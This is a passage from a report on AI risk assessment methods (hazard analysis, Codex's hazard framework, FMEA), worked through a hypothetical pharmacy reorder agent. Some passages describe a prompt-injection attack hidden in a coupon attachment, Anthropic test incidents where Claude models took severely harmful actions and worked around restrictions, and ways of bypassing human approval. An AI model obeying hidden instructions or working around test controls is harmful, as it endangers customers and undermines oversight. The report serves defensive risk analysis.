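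The assumption that capabilities are known is harder to restore. Release notes for ordinary software list the new features because programmers built them one by one. A model's developers have no such list, so the pharmacy's staff would have to think of handwriting before they could test for it. Appendix B covers this under the difficulty of predicting failures that come from emergent properties, meaning abilities and behaviours that nobody designed in. UC Berkeley researchers, commenting on NIST's second draft, agreed that such properties call for particular approaches.

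Updates can also make a system safer. In the recreated incident scenarios, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 31–33% of runs, compared with the earlier 82%. An assessor still using the old figure would have overstated the risk in those scenarios by a factor of about two and a half. After an update, an old figure can be too high or too low, and only a new test can show which.

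### No record of failures

When the pharmacy launches its agent, it has no record of that agent injuring a customer. This is true of any new product, and the team can estimate the underlying factors instead, as the Open Group advises. The pharmacy can also gather evidence about an agent much faster than about a new employee, by running the agent on a year of old customer messages over a weekend with the reorder tool disconnected. This gives the team outcomes to count, although the rest of an old conversation no longer fits once the agent replies differently from the employee who first answered.

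After the launch, people notice a broken ordering system within minutes, but a wrong answer that reads well may never reach anyone who recognises the error. The Philadelphia tip stayed in the police website's records for 81 days, and the police did not find it themselves. If the pharmacy's log lists no injuries after six months, either the agent has caused none or nobody has connected the injuries with it.

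Searching the records afterwards is possible but difficult. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three of its four serious incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, where the company later found the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no further case of similar severity.

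Dividing the four incidents by the 481 million transcripts would not give a valid failure rate, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of a connection through which the model could have done such damage. The four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are not independent. No rate can be calculated for the milder cases, such as the false tip. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed.

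Past incident rates are weak evidence of how often a new model will fail, as they are for anything new. The problem is worse for AI because new versions come out quickly and many failures go unnoticed. But AI systems are also easier to test at large scale before release, which partly compensates.

### New in kind or in degree

Ordinary software can also cause harm without a breach, produce varying results and lack a history on which to base estimates. These problems are more frequent or harder to notice in AI systems, but existing methods can handle them if the team widens its list of losses, repeats its tests and updates its estimates.

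The remaining difficulties all arise because nobody wrote the rules the model follows. As a result, a pharmacist cannot find the faulty sentence, passing one test is weak evidence of how the model will handle the next message, and the seller cannot list everything a new version can do. For the same reason, an agent can take an action that nobody planned.

Given enough time, a bank's engineers can trace a wrong payment to the instructions that caused it, correct them, and show why the same error cannot recur. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a wrong answer from a large model. Large conventional systems are still opaque in some ways, since no single person understands all the code in a bank and its behavior sometimes surprises its own engineers. For an assessor with two weeks and no access to the code, the practical difference may be small.

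### Separate methods or extended ones

While NIST was preparing its AI framework, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) asked whether AI poses fundamentally different risks from existing digital systems. Andrew Grotto, a cybersecurity policy scholar at Stanford, argued against treating AI separately. NIST similarly acknowledged in its first draft (quoted here from a copy annotated by the consultancy Avanade) that many activities for managing AI risk "are common to managing risk for other types of technology".

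The incidents above support his view. The coupon attack on the pharmacy exploited weaknesses in both the model and the reorder tool. If an AI team examines the model and an IT team examines the tool, each may assume the other has dealt with the problem. Anthropic's four serious incidents also required both a misconfigured network and a model that kept going.

Two projects have tried to extend the existing methods in detail. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, published *SAFE-AI* in 2025. It links AI-specific threats to the controls in NIST's general security catalogue, so that assessors can see which familiar controls need to be reassessed. In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of overlays, each of which selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one type of system. There were separate overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of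 agents and AI developers. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

Some controls carry over to the pharmacy almost unchanged. One is least privilege, which means giving each user only the access needed for the job. For the agent, this would mean limiting the reorder tool to the account of the customer in the chat, and accepting an order only after the customer has answered the health question by pressing a button. The customer must press the button herself, because a hidden instruction could make the agent answer for her.

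Input validation works poorly for AI systems. This control rejects input that does not have the expected form, such as letters in a date field. A chat message has no expected form, and the instruction hidden in the coupon is ordinary English. A filter can search for suspicious phrases, but unlike a format check, it can only estimate whether the input should be rejected.

Both projects also keep the security focus of the catalogue they extend. They should help the pharmacy defend against the coupon's publisher, and might well have led someone to block form submissions in Anthropic's test. They do much less to protect the customer who gets bad advice about ibuprofen, and hardly anything to protect the 15 Spanish speakers whose warnings the agent misses each month.

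The pharmacy would do better with a single assessment and a single list of risks, with the security controls extended as MITRE and NIST propose. The six tests are consistent with Grotto's objection to a separate organisation for AI risk, but they are evidence against using the security team's usual starting point for every risk. A team that begins by asking who might attack, or which component is weak, has no reason to compare missed warnings in English and Spanish. It would have to begin by asking how customers could be harmed.

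## Hazards: starting from harm instead of attack

Safety engineers usually begin by listing the states of a system that could injure someone, then work back to the causes and decide what to change. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, describes how to do this for military equipment. The current issue, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), amends the 2012 text.

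### One row of a preliminary hazard analysis

The work starts early in a design with a preliminary hazard analysis. A team goes through the system's parts, its connections to other systems, the mistakes its operators might make, and the commands its software can give. It estimates the severity and likelihood of each hazard, proposes controls, and rates the hazard again as it should be once the controls are in place. The pharmacy's analysis might include this row:

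| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The pharmacy ships a medicine that the customer should not take at present |
| Source | The agent can reorder without a pharmacist's approval |
| Triggers | The customer wrongly says that nothing has changed, or an attachment contains a hidden instruction |
| Effect | Internal bleeding, which can be fatal |
| Severity | 1 (catastrophic) |
| Likelihood | C (occasional) |
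| Initial risk | High |
| Control | Check each order against the doctor's list of current medicines |
| After the control | 1D (serious) |

An earlier edition of the standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C*, defines severity by the "worst credible mishap". Most customers who take a blood thinner they should have paused will recover even if they bleed, but some could die, so the team enters 1 for severity.

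The likelihood classes are A (frequent), B (probable), C (occasional), D (remote) and E (improbable). If one in ten of the pharmacy's two bleeding injuries a year is fatal, there is one death every five years on average. If the pharmacy expects to run the agent for five years, a death is "likely to occur sometime" in the system's life, which is the definition of occasional. If the control stops nine in ten bad orders, the chance of a death over the five years falls to about 10%, which is remote.

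This result depends on what the team counts as one system. A death every five years is also one death per 6 million conversations, and the standard generally treats anything below one in a million as improbable. A team that rated each conversation separately would therefore rate the same deaths 1E, a medium risk. MIL-STD-882C has a note that assessors should define the size of the fleet. For an AI agent, this means stating the number of conversations and the period with every likelihood class.

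MIL-STD-882E also warns that the failure probability of a software function cannot be based on historical data, so for software it adds a second rating that combines severity with how much control the software has. The pharmacy's agent would probably fall in the top control category, because nobody can stop an ordinary reorder before it ships. Since an error could also kill someone, the standard would then require its most demanding checks: an analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. The pharmacy's engineers can do these checks on the code around the model, but not on the model itself. If the team leaves any of them undone, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. If a pharmacist had to confirm every reorder, backed up by independent safeguards, the agent would drop two control categories and the standard would no longer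 require the code analysis. This is useful for AI because the team can lower the rating by reducing the agent's authority, without first estimating how often the model fails.

The standard also ranks controls from best to worst: a design without the hazard, a design that reduces the risk, protective devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. Teams should avoid relying on procedures and training alone when the harm could be catastrophic or critical. The pharmacy's instruction to the model to ask the health question works much like a procedure for staff, so by this ranking it should not be the only control against a fatal bleed.

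### What OpenAI tested before it rated Codex

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, carried out an early hazard analysis of a large language model, Codex. OpenAI had trained the model further on public code so that it could write programs from descriptions in English. Programmers used Codex through an API (a connection for other companies' software) and through the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, July 2022) describes the method and some of its results.

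The team assessing Codex began with capability tests. Nobody yet knew what the model could do or how it would fail, so the team had no basis for saying which harms were possible, let alone likely. They admit that starting with the tests may seem counter-intuitive.

The tests used increasingly complex requests. Codex handled relationships between two or three variables fairly well but did poorly with four or more. It could follow a simple rule, such as never dividing by zero, but failed every test that required several processes to run at once and share data correctly. It worked best on problems that fit in a single function or module, and it could not handle a high-level request such as the requirements for an aircraft. Changing one important word in a request often determined whether the code was right. These were expert judgements, and the researchers say that interpreting the outputs took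 a human specialist considerable effort.

The team then needed a severity scale. The military one grades injuries, environmental damage and money, and has no place for a model that discriminates or misleads. Khlaaf and her co-authors therefore defined four losses:

- Direct harm includes physical or psychological injury, damage to property, denial of important services and violations of human rights.
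- Incitement, manipulation or radicalisation means that the model's output is a significant cause of someone harming themselves or others, or joining extremists.
- Discriminatory harm means that the output helps to perpetuate systemic harm against a group.
- Consequential error means that people or institutions make bad judgements because of the output, and someone's quality of life suffers.

They worked these losses into the four military categories. Both scales also grade environmental damage, which the table leaves out.

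| Category | MIL-STD-882E | Codex analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million | Death, permanent total disability, direct harm, or loss of the system |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million | Permanent partial disability; injuries, incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may put several people in hospital; consequential error for many people |
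| 3. Marginal (Codex: major) | An injury that costs at least a day's work, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million | Injury or consequential error for a few people |
| 4. Negligible (Codex: minor) | An injury that costs no working day, or a loss below $100,000 | Injury or consequential error with no long-term harm |

The new categories have some flaws. "Direct harm" appears next to death, although the first loss is broad enough to include emotional distress and damaged property. Discrimination seems to count as critical only if it may put people in hospital, which would exclude most unfair loan decisions unless the assessor treats them as consequential errors. Khlaaf broadened this in her 2023 paper to discrimination that may result in mental or physical harm.

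### From rating to decision

Codex was too new for the team to calculate probabilities, so it used the military classes A to E and chose among them partly from the capability tests. Severity and likelihood together led to one of four decisions:

| Likelihood | 1. Catastrophic | 2. Critical | 3. Major | 4. Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent | Stop | Stop | Stop | Management review |
| B. Probable | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Management review |
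| C. Occasional | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept |
| D. Remote | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Management review | Accept |
| E. Improbable | Management review | Management review | Management review | Accept |

"Stop" means that the risk is unacceptable and the company must halt operations and fix the problem at once. A risk marked "management review" is acceptable once managers have reviewed it. The paper works through three sample hazards:

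| Hazard | Before controls | Main controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps someone build an aerospace or weapons system | 1E | Limit the number of requests and the generation of helper functions | 3E |
| Codex writes code that treats groups unfairly | 2B | Usage policies, blocked outputs, documentation, better training data | 2C |
| Codex adds more bugs to code that already has some | 2B | Security analysis tools, further training, documentation | 2C |

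In the first row, a Codex user describes a weapons or aerospace system in general terms and gets working code for parts of it. Malicious groups could then build systems that previously only states could build, and people could die. The controls lower the severity by two categories, but 1E and 3E lead to the same decision, so the controls don't change what OpenAI should do. It is also odd that the controls lower the severity. A limit on requests makes a weapon harder to build, which would normally lower the likelihood, but the likelihood was already in the lowest class. The researchers may have meant that users could build only less dangerous systems under these limits, but they don't explain this.

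The second row concerns code that sorts people by gender, race or similar characteristics. Their example is code that assumes there are only two genders, which a programmer uses in an application that misgenders people. They add that the distribution of the harm matters here as well as its severity and likelihood, because a small average harm may fall almost entirely on one group. The controls move the rating by only one letter, from 2B to 2C, but this time the decision changes from stopping operations to letting the company's senior managers decide whether to accept the risk.

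In the third row, a programmer asks Copilot to improve code that contains a mistake, and Codex continues in the same style with more mistakes. The resulting program may be insecure and expose its users' data. This rating also moves from 2B to 2C.

For both rows, permission to continue depends on whether the controls reduce the harm from probable to occasional. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that how much each control lowers a rating is still an open question, and they list ways to find out, such as red teaming, human evaluation and repeated capability tests. Until someone does this work, the 2C ratings are forecasts of what the controls will achieve, but a manager reading the table could easily mistake them for results.

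### A likelihood that went out of date

The first row has a rating of 1E because Codex could not yet write code beyond "tightly specified, constrained problem instances or narrow tasks". The rating therefore depended on the model's limits and gave little information about how many people might want to build a weapon or how well OpenAI would stop them.

By December 2026 those limits are gone. AI coding agents plan, write and run programs that span many files, correct their own errors, and regularly complete jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer. If an assessor re-rated the row for one of these agents, the severity would still be 1, because the worst credible outcome is still death. The likelihood is harder to rate. Someone who wants to build a weapon also needs materials, hardware and a place to test it, and the model may refuse to help. These obstacles are good reasons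 not to call the harm probable. But the original reason for the E would no longer apply, so to keep that rating the assessor would need evidence that the obstacles keep the chance of a death at the improbable level.

D is the lowest class that seems defensible without such evidence. Senior managers have to decide whether to accept a risk rated 1D, while a rating of 1C would require the company to stop operations. A change of one or two letters therefore matters greatly in this row, whereas the two-category improvement from the original controls changed nothing.

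The controls also suit current models less well. In 2022, limiting helper functions (small pieces of code that support a larger program) was a plausible way to keep Codex away from complex systems. A coding agent that couldn't write them today would be almost useless. A cap on the number of requests still works, but it restricts users less when one request can produce a whole program. An assessor can't keep the 3E rating without reassessing it, because it was based on both the old model and the old limits.

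Khlaaf and her co-authors expected some of this. They wrote that the risk might grow as the model advanced, and listed continuous testing of its capabilities as the check on this row. The Department of Defense similarly requires its programmes to watch for changes in software, users and missions throughout a system's life, and to obtain formal acceptance again if the risk increases.

An assessor can make it easier to notice when a rating has expired by writing down the fact it depends on and a way to test that fact. The Codex row might have read "E, as long as the model fails our tests on programs with several modules". Whoever ran those tests on the next model would then have known which rating to reopen. The pharmacy could also have protected itself from the handwriting problem by recording that one of its likelihoods assumed the agent would pass photographs of doctors' notes to a pharmacist.

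### Stating where the system may work

The Codex analysis sorted the sources of hazards under headings such as applications, alignment, system design, and law. A year later, Khlaaf criticised her own earlier framework because these headings were too general to lead an assessor to particular hazards. Her 2023 proposal was to describe the operational design domain first, under five headings, and then to look for hazards where the headings meet. For the pharmacy's agent, the description might begin like this:

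| Heading | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Questions about orders and medicines, refunds, repeat orders | New medicines, changes of dose, diagnosis |
| Users and others involved | Adults ordering for themselves | Children, and people ordering for someone else |
| Vector (how data and commands get in and out) | Typed messages, text files, order records, the refund and reorder tools | Photographs and handwritten notes |
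| Protected characteristics | Adults of all ages, in English or Spanish | Other languages, and pregnancy |
| Assets | The customer's own record, refunds for past orders | Other customers' records |

Anything in the right-hand column goes to a pharmacist or another employee, or is blocked.

Khlaaf asks assessors to consider every heading, even those that do not look risky. Suppose the pharmacy had not yet put pregnancy in the right-hand column. The team combines "pregnancy" with "repeat orders" and "order records", and notices that some common blood-pressure tablets can harm a fetus. A newly pregnant customer could ask for her usual tablets and, when the agent asks whether her health has changed, say no because she feels well. The record has no field for pregnancy, so the order would go through. The pharmacy can now ask directly about pregnancy before it repeats these medicines.

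The heading for users also covers the people who supervise the system, because Khlaaf argues that companies often put a human "in the loop" without specifying that person's role. The possible roles she lists include correcting the system, taking responsibility for it, and merely being a "warm body". The pharmacists who review a sample of completed reorders can discover that the agent often skips the health question, but they cannot stop a parcel that has already left. If an assessor wrote only "pharmacist oversight", readers would not know which of these the pharmacists can do.

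The method has two practical weaknesses. First, the team has to choose among many combinations. Khlaaf lists 19 protected characteristics, and with five kinds of user, five vectors and three assets, a single application already has 1,425 combinations. Second, her paper doesn't cover how to estimate likelihood, which would help the team choose. Her sample row describes a skin-cancer detector that was trained on too few examples of darker skin and may therefore miss cancers on it. She rates it 2B but doesn't show how she arrived at the B, which is the likelihood class.

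The other weakness is that a conversation can leave the domain in one sentence. A customer asks about her own inhaler and then adds, "How much of it can I give my son?" The agent has to notice the change and hand over to a pharmacist, and it will sometimes fail. A written domain protects customers only as far as it is enforced, so the pharmacy has to test how often the agent continues outside it. Exclusions can also be unfair. If the agent serves only English and Spanish speakers, a customer who writes in Vietnamese avoids its mistakes but may wait a day for a pharmacist.

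### Models with no fixed domain

The pharmacy can state its agent's purpose more easily than the company that trained the underlying model can. That company sells the same model to pharmacies, law firms and schools, and its customers invent uses it does not know about. An assessment method that requires a stated domain may therefore seem to exclude the systems that most need assessing.

Khlaaf replies that each intended use needs its own assessment, even when several uses share a risk, because the causes and consequences can differ. She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a generic vehicle. She thinks it would be unproductive to insist on first evaluating a general model for every conceivable task.

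This is convincing for the pharmacy, because testing the model on thousands of general medical questions would not reveal that the order record lacks a field for pregnancy. But the reply covers only intended uses. The person in the first Codex row who wants to build a weapon will not commission a risk assessment. The danger comes from what the model can do for anyone who has access to it, and the pharmacy has neither the means nor any reason to study that danger.

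Aviation is a better comparison than the generic vehicle. Regulators certify an engine, which its manufacturer may sell for several kinds of aircraft, and then certify each kind of aircraft separately. Similarly, the developer would assess what the model can do and how people could misuse it, and the pharmacy would assess the agent it has built. The Codex analysis was close to a developer's assessment, since it examined a model that OpenAI offered to many users through an API. The developer's task is harder than the engine maker's, because an engine has a known maximum thrust, while nobody has a complete list of a model's abilities.

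### Two scales for severity

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* is a scale for rating harms that people have already reported, whereas the Codex categories are for rating harms that might happen. It covers 13 kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, psychological harm and child sexual exploitation, and rates each on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. A language model assigns the ratings to incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The tracker's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents.

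The Codex scale gives the harm to the customer with the coupon a single rating. Because she was the only person injured, that rating is "major", or "catastrophic" if the assessor considers the worst credible outcome. The MIT scale would rate her bleeding as physical harm and rate any distress or financial loss separately. Its 13 ratings preserve more information, but before a manager can use them to make a decision, they have to decide how a severe financial loss compares with a moderate injury. Catastrophic is 1 in the Codex analysis but was 5 in an earlier version of the MIT AI Incident Tracker, so anyone who merges spreadsheets from the two should use the category names instead of the numbers.

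The MIT scale rates individual incidents, so it does not capture harm that builds up over many events. The agent's 15 missed warnings a month among Spanish speakers might never enter the database, because no single customer would see the pattern. The Codex analysis is better suited to such harm, since discriminatory harm is one of its four losses and its assessors considered how harm was distributed. The tracker's counts are also a poor basis for estimating likelihood, because people report incidents voluntarily and nobody knows how many uses of AI passed without one. The MIT AI Incident Tracker warns of sampling bias and recommends treating its patterns as indicative. Its 13 headings are still a good checklist for a team that has considered only injuries and financial losses.

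Assessors need to decide separately how to rate near misses. An older scale in the AI Incident Database put people who were "nearly injured" in the same class as people who were injured. The MIT scale builds on *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, a framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The framework separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur. If a customer recognises the blood thinner as a mistake and sends it back, the harm that occurred is negligible, but the next customer might take the tablets. The pharmacy would need separate log entries for what happened to this customer and for the worst that could credibly have happened.

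## Failure modes: what FMEA can and cannot find in machine learning

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team takes the parts of a product or the steps of a process one at a time, lists the ways each can fail, and traces the effects of each failure. A hazard analysis instead starts from a harm and works back to its causes. Aerospace and car companies have long used FMEA, and hospitals began using it in the early 1990s. Some engineers now apply it to machine learning, though Khlaaf argues that it does not suit AI.

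### Filling in the rows

The team begins with a flowchart of how the pharmacy's agent handles a reorder. The agent reads the request, looks up the order record, asks the health question, interprets the answer and places the order. Each way a step can fail gets its own row in a table, with the effect, the cause and any existing control.

The team then gives the row three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect would be, and occurrence measures how often the failure happens. Detection measures how likely the existing controls are to miss the failure, from 1 (almost certain to catch it in time) to 10 (almost certain to miss it). The product of the three ratings is the risk priority number (RPN), which lies between 1 and 1,000. The team works on the rows with the highest numbers first, and rates each row again after the fix.

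Here are two rows from the pharmacy's FMEA:

| Field | Ulcer row | Refund row |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Interpret the answer to the health question | Choose the order to refund |
| Failure mode | The agent overlooks the customer's mention of an ulcer | The agent refunds the wrong order |
| Effect | The customer receives a blood thinner that could make her bleed | The customer gets too little money back and has to complain |
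| Cause | She mentions the ulcer in passing, in unusual words | She placed two orders on the same day |
| Current control | Pharmacists review a sample of completed reorders | Staff review a sample of refunds |
| Severity | 9 | 6 |
| Occurrence | 4 (a few times a year) | 6 (a few times a month) |
| Detection | 8 | 8 |
| RPN | **288** | **288** |

### What the risk priority number hides

Over a year, the failure in the ulcer row might expose three customers to a serious bleed, while the one in the refund row might annoy forty. Both have an RPN of 288, so they rank as equally urgent. Nine combinations of ratings give that score, and two of them have a severity of only 4.

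The ratings are ordinal, so multiplying them has no clearer meaning than it does in a risk matrix. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, point out that only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products, so rows with different risks can easily have the same product.

The arithmetic also distorts the value of improvements. In the ulcer row, lowering the occurrence score by one point reduces the RPN by 72, while lowering the severity score by one point reduces it by only 32. A manager whose target is a lower RPN would choose the first, even if the second did more for customers. Shebl and colleagues warn that teams can end up trying to reduce the numbers instead of protecting patients.

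*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports a real case of this kind, from a British radiotherapy centre's FMEA of lung treatment. The highest RPN was 400, for coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily (severity 5, occurrence 8, detection 10). Overriding a failed dose check had a severity of 9 but a lower RPN of 360.

The car industry has gradually moved away from the RPN. Quality Digest describes an older rule that any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention whatever its RPN. The US industry body AIAG (2008) suggested in the fourth edition of its FMEA manual that teams should not use the RPN as their main measure of risk. In April 2019, AIAG and its German counterpart VDA replaced the RPN with the action priority method, as Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)* reports. SAE International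 (2021) added the method to its FMEA standard.

With action priority, the team looks up a row's three ratings in a table to find whether its priority is high, medium or low. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. The team must act on a high-priority row and should act on a medium-priority one. The ulcer row gets a high priority and the refund row a medium one, which is the order most people would want.

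This improves the ranking but not the ratings. If the pharmacy's team wrongly believes that the agent almost never overlooks an ulcer, the row can still get a low priority.

### An FMEA of how a model is built

A trained model has no separate parts whose failures an engineer could list. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) therefore analyse the process of building it. Their paper, *Introducing the ML FMEA*, adapts process FMEA, which manufacturers use to find faults in production steps. Most of the team works at Torc Robotics, a self-driving vehicle company, and one member works at the testing company TÜV Rheinland. In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, Schmitt describes the model as the output of a process and says that "if we have a quality process we'll have a quality model".

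The method divides development into eleven steps, each with several possible failures and at least one mitigation. The table gives one example for each step.

| Step | Possible failure | Suggested mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The team asks for too little data | Define the problem clearly |
| 2. Collect data | The data are incomplete | Sample widely, including rare events |
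| 3. Ingest data | Delays leave the model with outdated information | Check the data for accuracy and completeness |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt data get through | Check the structure of every record automatically |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Standardise data cleaning |
| 6. Train model | The team chooses the wrong algorithm | Search automatically for the best training settings |
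| 7. Tune model | Irrelevant inputs reduce accuracy | Remove them |
| 8. Analyse model | The team relies on a single measure | Use several measures |
| 9. Deploy model | Nobody can undo a bad release | Build in a way to return to the old version |
| 10. Validate model | The test data do not resemble real use | Test with real-world data |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Performance drifts unnoticed | Monitor for drift |

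Some of these pairs are poorly matched. Checking data for completeness does not fix late delivery, and better settings do not fix a wrong choice of algorithm. In the talk, Schmitt suggested a better way to choose the algorithm, which was to train two or three kinds of model on the same data and compare them.

The template has these failures, causes and mitigations already filled in, along with guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" that prompt the team to think of more. The team adds the effects and the ratings. Suppose the pharmacy trains its agent further on old customer conversations. One row of the template could then become:

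| Column | Template | Pharmacy's version |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Preprocess data | Prepare old conversations for training |
| Guide word | Missing | Missing |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data preprocessing | The training data contain too few health warnings in Spanish |
| Cause | Poor handling of missing values | Engineers delete every conversation without a pharmacist's label, and most Spanish ones have none |
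| Control | Standardise data cleaning | Count the conversations that each cleaning step removes, by language |
| Effect | Left to the team | The agent overlooks more warnings in Spanish |
| Severity × occurrence × detection | Left to the team | 9 × 5 × 7 = 315 |

The engineer who deletes the unlabelled conversations probably doesn't know that this could end with a customer bleeding. Schmitt explains that the severity rating therefore comes from the FMEA of the whole system. For the pharmacy, that rating is the 9 in the ulcer row. Used this way, FMEA can find a plausible cause for the difference between the 2% and 10% rates of missed warnings, and the remedy would be inexpensive.

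The method is still unproven in practice. The paper has no worked application, though Torc said in the talk that it had spent several months trying the method on a real model. The presenters also stressed that the method does not replace a hazard analysis, which has to come first. The pharmacy faces a further obstacle because it rents its model. It can fill in rows for the data it adds and for deployment, but only the AI company knows how it collected and cleaned the original training data.

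### Using a published list of failures

A team can rate only the failures it has thought of, but a published list can suggest others. One such list, Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, came from an FMEA of current and expected AI agents. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the company's AI Red Team began with failures it had found by attacking Microsoft's own agents. It then asked other groups in the company to check and refine the list, and afterward interviewed outside developers.

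The taxonomy separates security failures, in which a system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which often harm users or society. It also separates failures that occur only in agents, such as those in messages between agents, from older problems that matter more in agents, such as hallucination. One of Microsoft's safety examples is a system that serves some users worse than others without being instructed to. This happens to the pharmacy's Spanish-speaking customers, so a team working through the list would have a reason to measure performance in the two languages separately.

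In June 2026, after a year of testing deployed agents, Microsoft added seven categories to its taxonomy of agent failure modes. They include tampered plug-ins, instructions hidden in images on a screen, and misleading material that an attacker introduces early in a long session. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) advises developers to ask whether each category can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it. The answers supply the failure mode, cause and current control for an FMEA row. The team still has to work out severity and occurrence, because these depend on what its own agent does.

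The list can also expose weaknesses in a proposed fix. Suppose the pharmacy responds to the ulcer row by having a pharmacist approve every reorder of a blood thinner, and lowers the detection rating from 8 to 2. Microsoft's testers exploited the bypassing of human approval more consistently than any other failure. One cause is consent fatigue, when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them. A pharmacist who has to approve a hundred nearly identical reorders each day might do the same, even if nobody is attacking the system. "Approves without reading" therefore needs a separate row, and the detection rating of 2 looks too low.

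Such a list is never finished. Microsoft says the year of testing disproved some of its original predictions and revealed failures it had not anticipated. All seven additions concern attacks, so a team that used only the update would overlook harm the agent does to customers when there is no attacker.

### Random failures and systematic ones

Khlaaf's objection to using FMEA for AI has three premises:

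- Engineers developed FMEA for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at rates they can measure. They know, for example, how long a certain type of valve lasts on average.
- Software fails systematically. In the definition she takes from the car-safety standard ISO 26262, a systematic failure has a certain cause that people can remove only by changing the design, the documentation or something similar. She argues that the problem is even greater for AI models, because their design does not determine what they learn.
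- Harm can emerge from the system as a whole, and an analysis of failed parts leaves it out.

She concludes that FMEA is at best one component of a wider assessment of the whole system, such as the military standard's hazard analysis.

A model's failures can look random. The pharmacy's agent overlooks 10% of warnings in Spanish, which resembles the failure rate of a valve. But if the pharmacy adds a second copy of the model to check the first, the two will tend to overlook the same messages, because they have learned the same weaknesses. Both could still overlook close to 10% of the warnings, rather than the 1% expected if they failed independently. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warns engineers not to multiply such failure rates. This supports Khlaaf's distinction between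 random and systematic failures, because adding a spare part works much better against random ones.

Defenders of the ML FMEA can reply that a process FMEA does not depend on random breakage, because it rates the steps people follow to make something. *Risk-Based Fault Detection Using Bayesian Networks* lists versions of FMEA for processes, designs, functions and software. Khlaaf's premise about hardware is therefore true of the FMEA she has in mind but not of every version. The reply also partly answers her premise about systematic failure. In the pharmacy's preprocessing row, the cause is a rule for deleting conversations, and the remedy is to change that rule, which is the kind of correction the ISO definition requires.

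It is only a partial answer because the occurrence rating loses its usual meaning. A factory repeats a production step thousands of times and can count the faults. The pharmacy prepares its training data only once, so the 5 in that row is the team's estimate of how likely it is that the engineers mistakenly deleted the Spanish conversations. Schmitt's claim that a quality process will produce a quality model is also too strong. The engineers might keep every Spanish conversation, and the agent might still overlook an unusual phrase for reasons that nobody can trace to any of the eleven steps.

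The reply does not address harm that occurs without a failed part. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it and takes the wrong action, although no single component appears to have failed. A similar case at the pharmacy is the customer who honestly says that nothing has changed.

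An FMEA team could add a row for her answer, just as hospital teams list mistakes by staff. Pan and colleagues extend FMEA in this direction with AI-FMEA, which covers the agent's conduct, its cycle of deciding and acting, and networks of several agents, as well as technical components. For unsafe actions, it lists excessive permissions among the causes, an attempt to do something destructive as a warning sign, and an independent check before the action among the controls. Their summary table has no numerical ratings. Such rows help with combinations that are already known, but going through a system one step at a time is a poor way to discover new ones. Safety engineers have a separate method for that, STPA.

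### Whether two teams find the same failures

The most direct evidence on whether FMEA gives repeatable results comes from hospitals, not from AI. In 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber recruited two teams from two hospitals in the same English health trust to each analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012) summarises the results in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*. Each team found about 50 failure modes, but only 17 were on both lists. The RPNs added up to 1,165 for one team and 4,518 for the other, and the teams did not agree on the five most important failures. They made 26 and 39 recommendations, nine of them shared.

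The small overlap suggests that both teams missed many failure modes. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two separate counts. The same method gives 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147 failure modes, of which the two teams together found 83. This estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to think of. Since some failures are more obvious than others, the true total is probably higher.

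This study compared only one pair of teams, and another pair might have agreed more. But other hospital studies also found large differences in ratings. At the radiotherapy centre, staff first rated 34 failure modes individually, and their ratings of severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points for half of them. The team then met to agree on common ratings, removed two failure modes and added four. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that different ways of combining the members' scores led to different priorities. They favour agreeing on scores through discussion, because people then have to explain their reasons.

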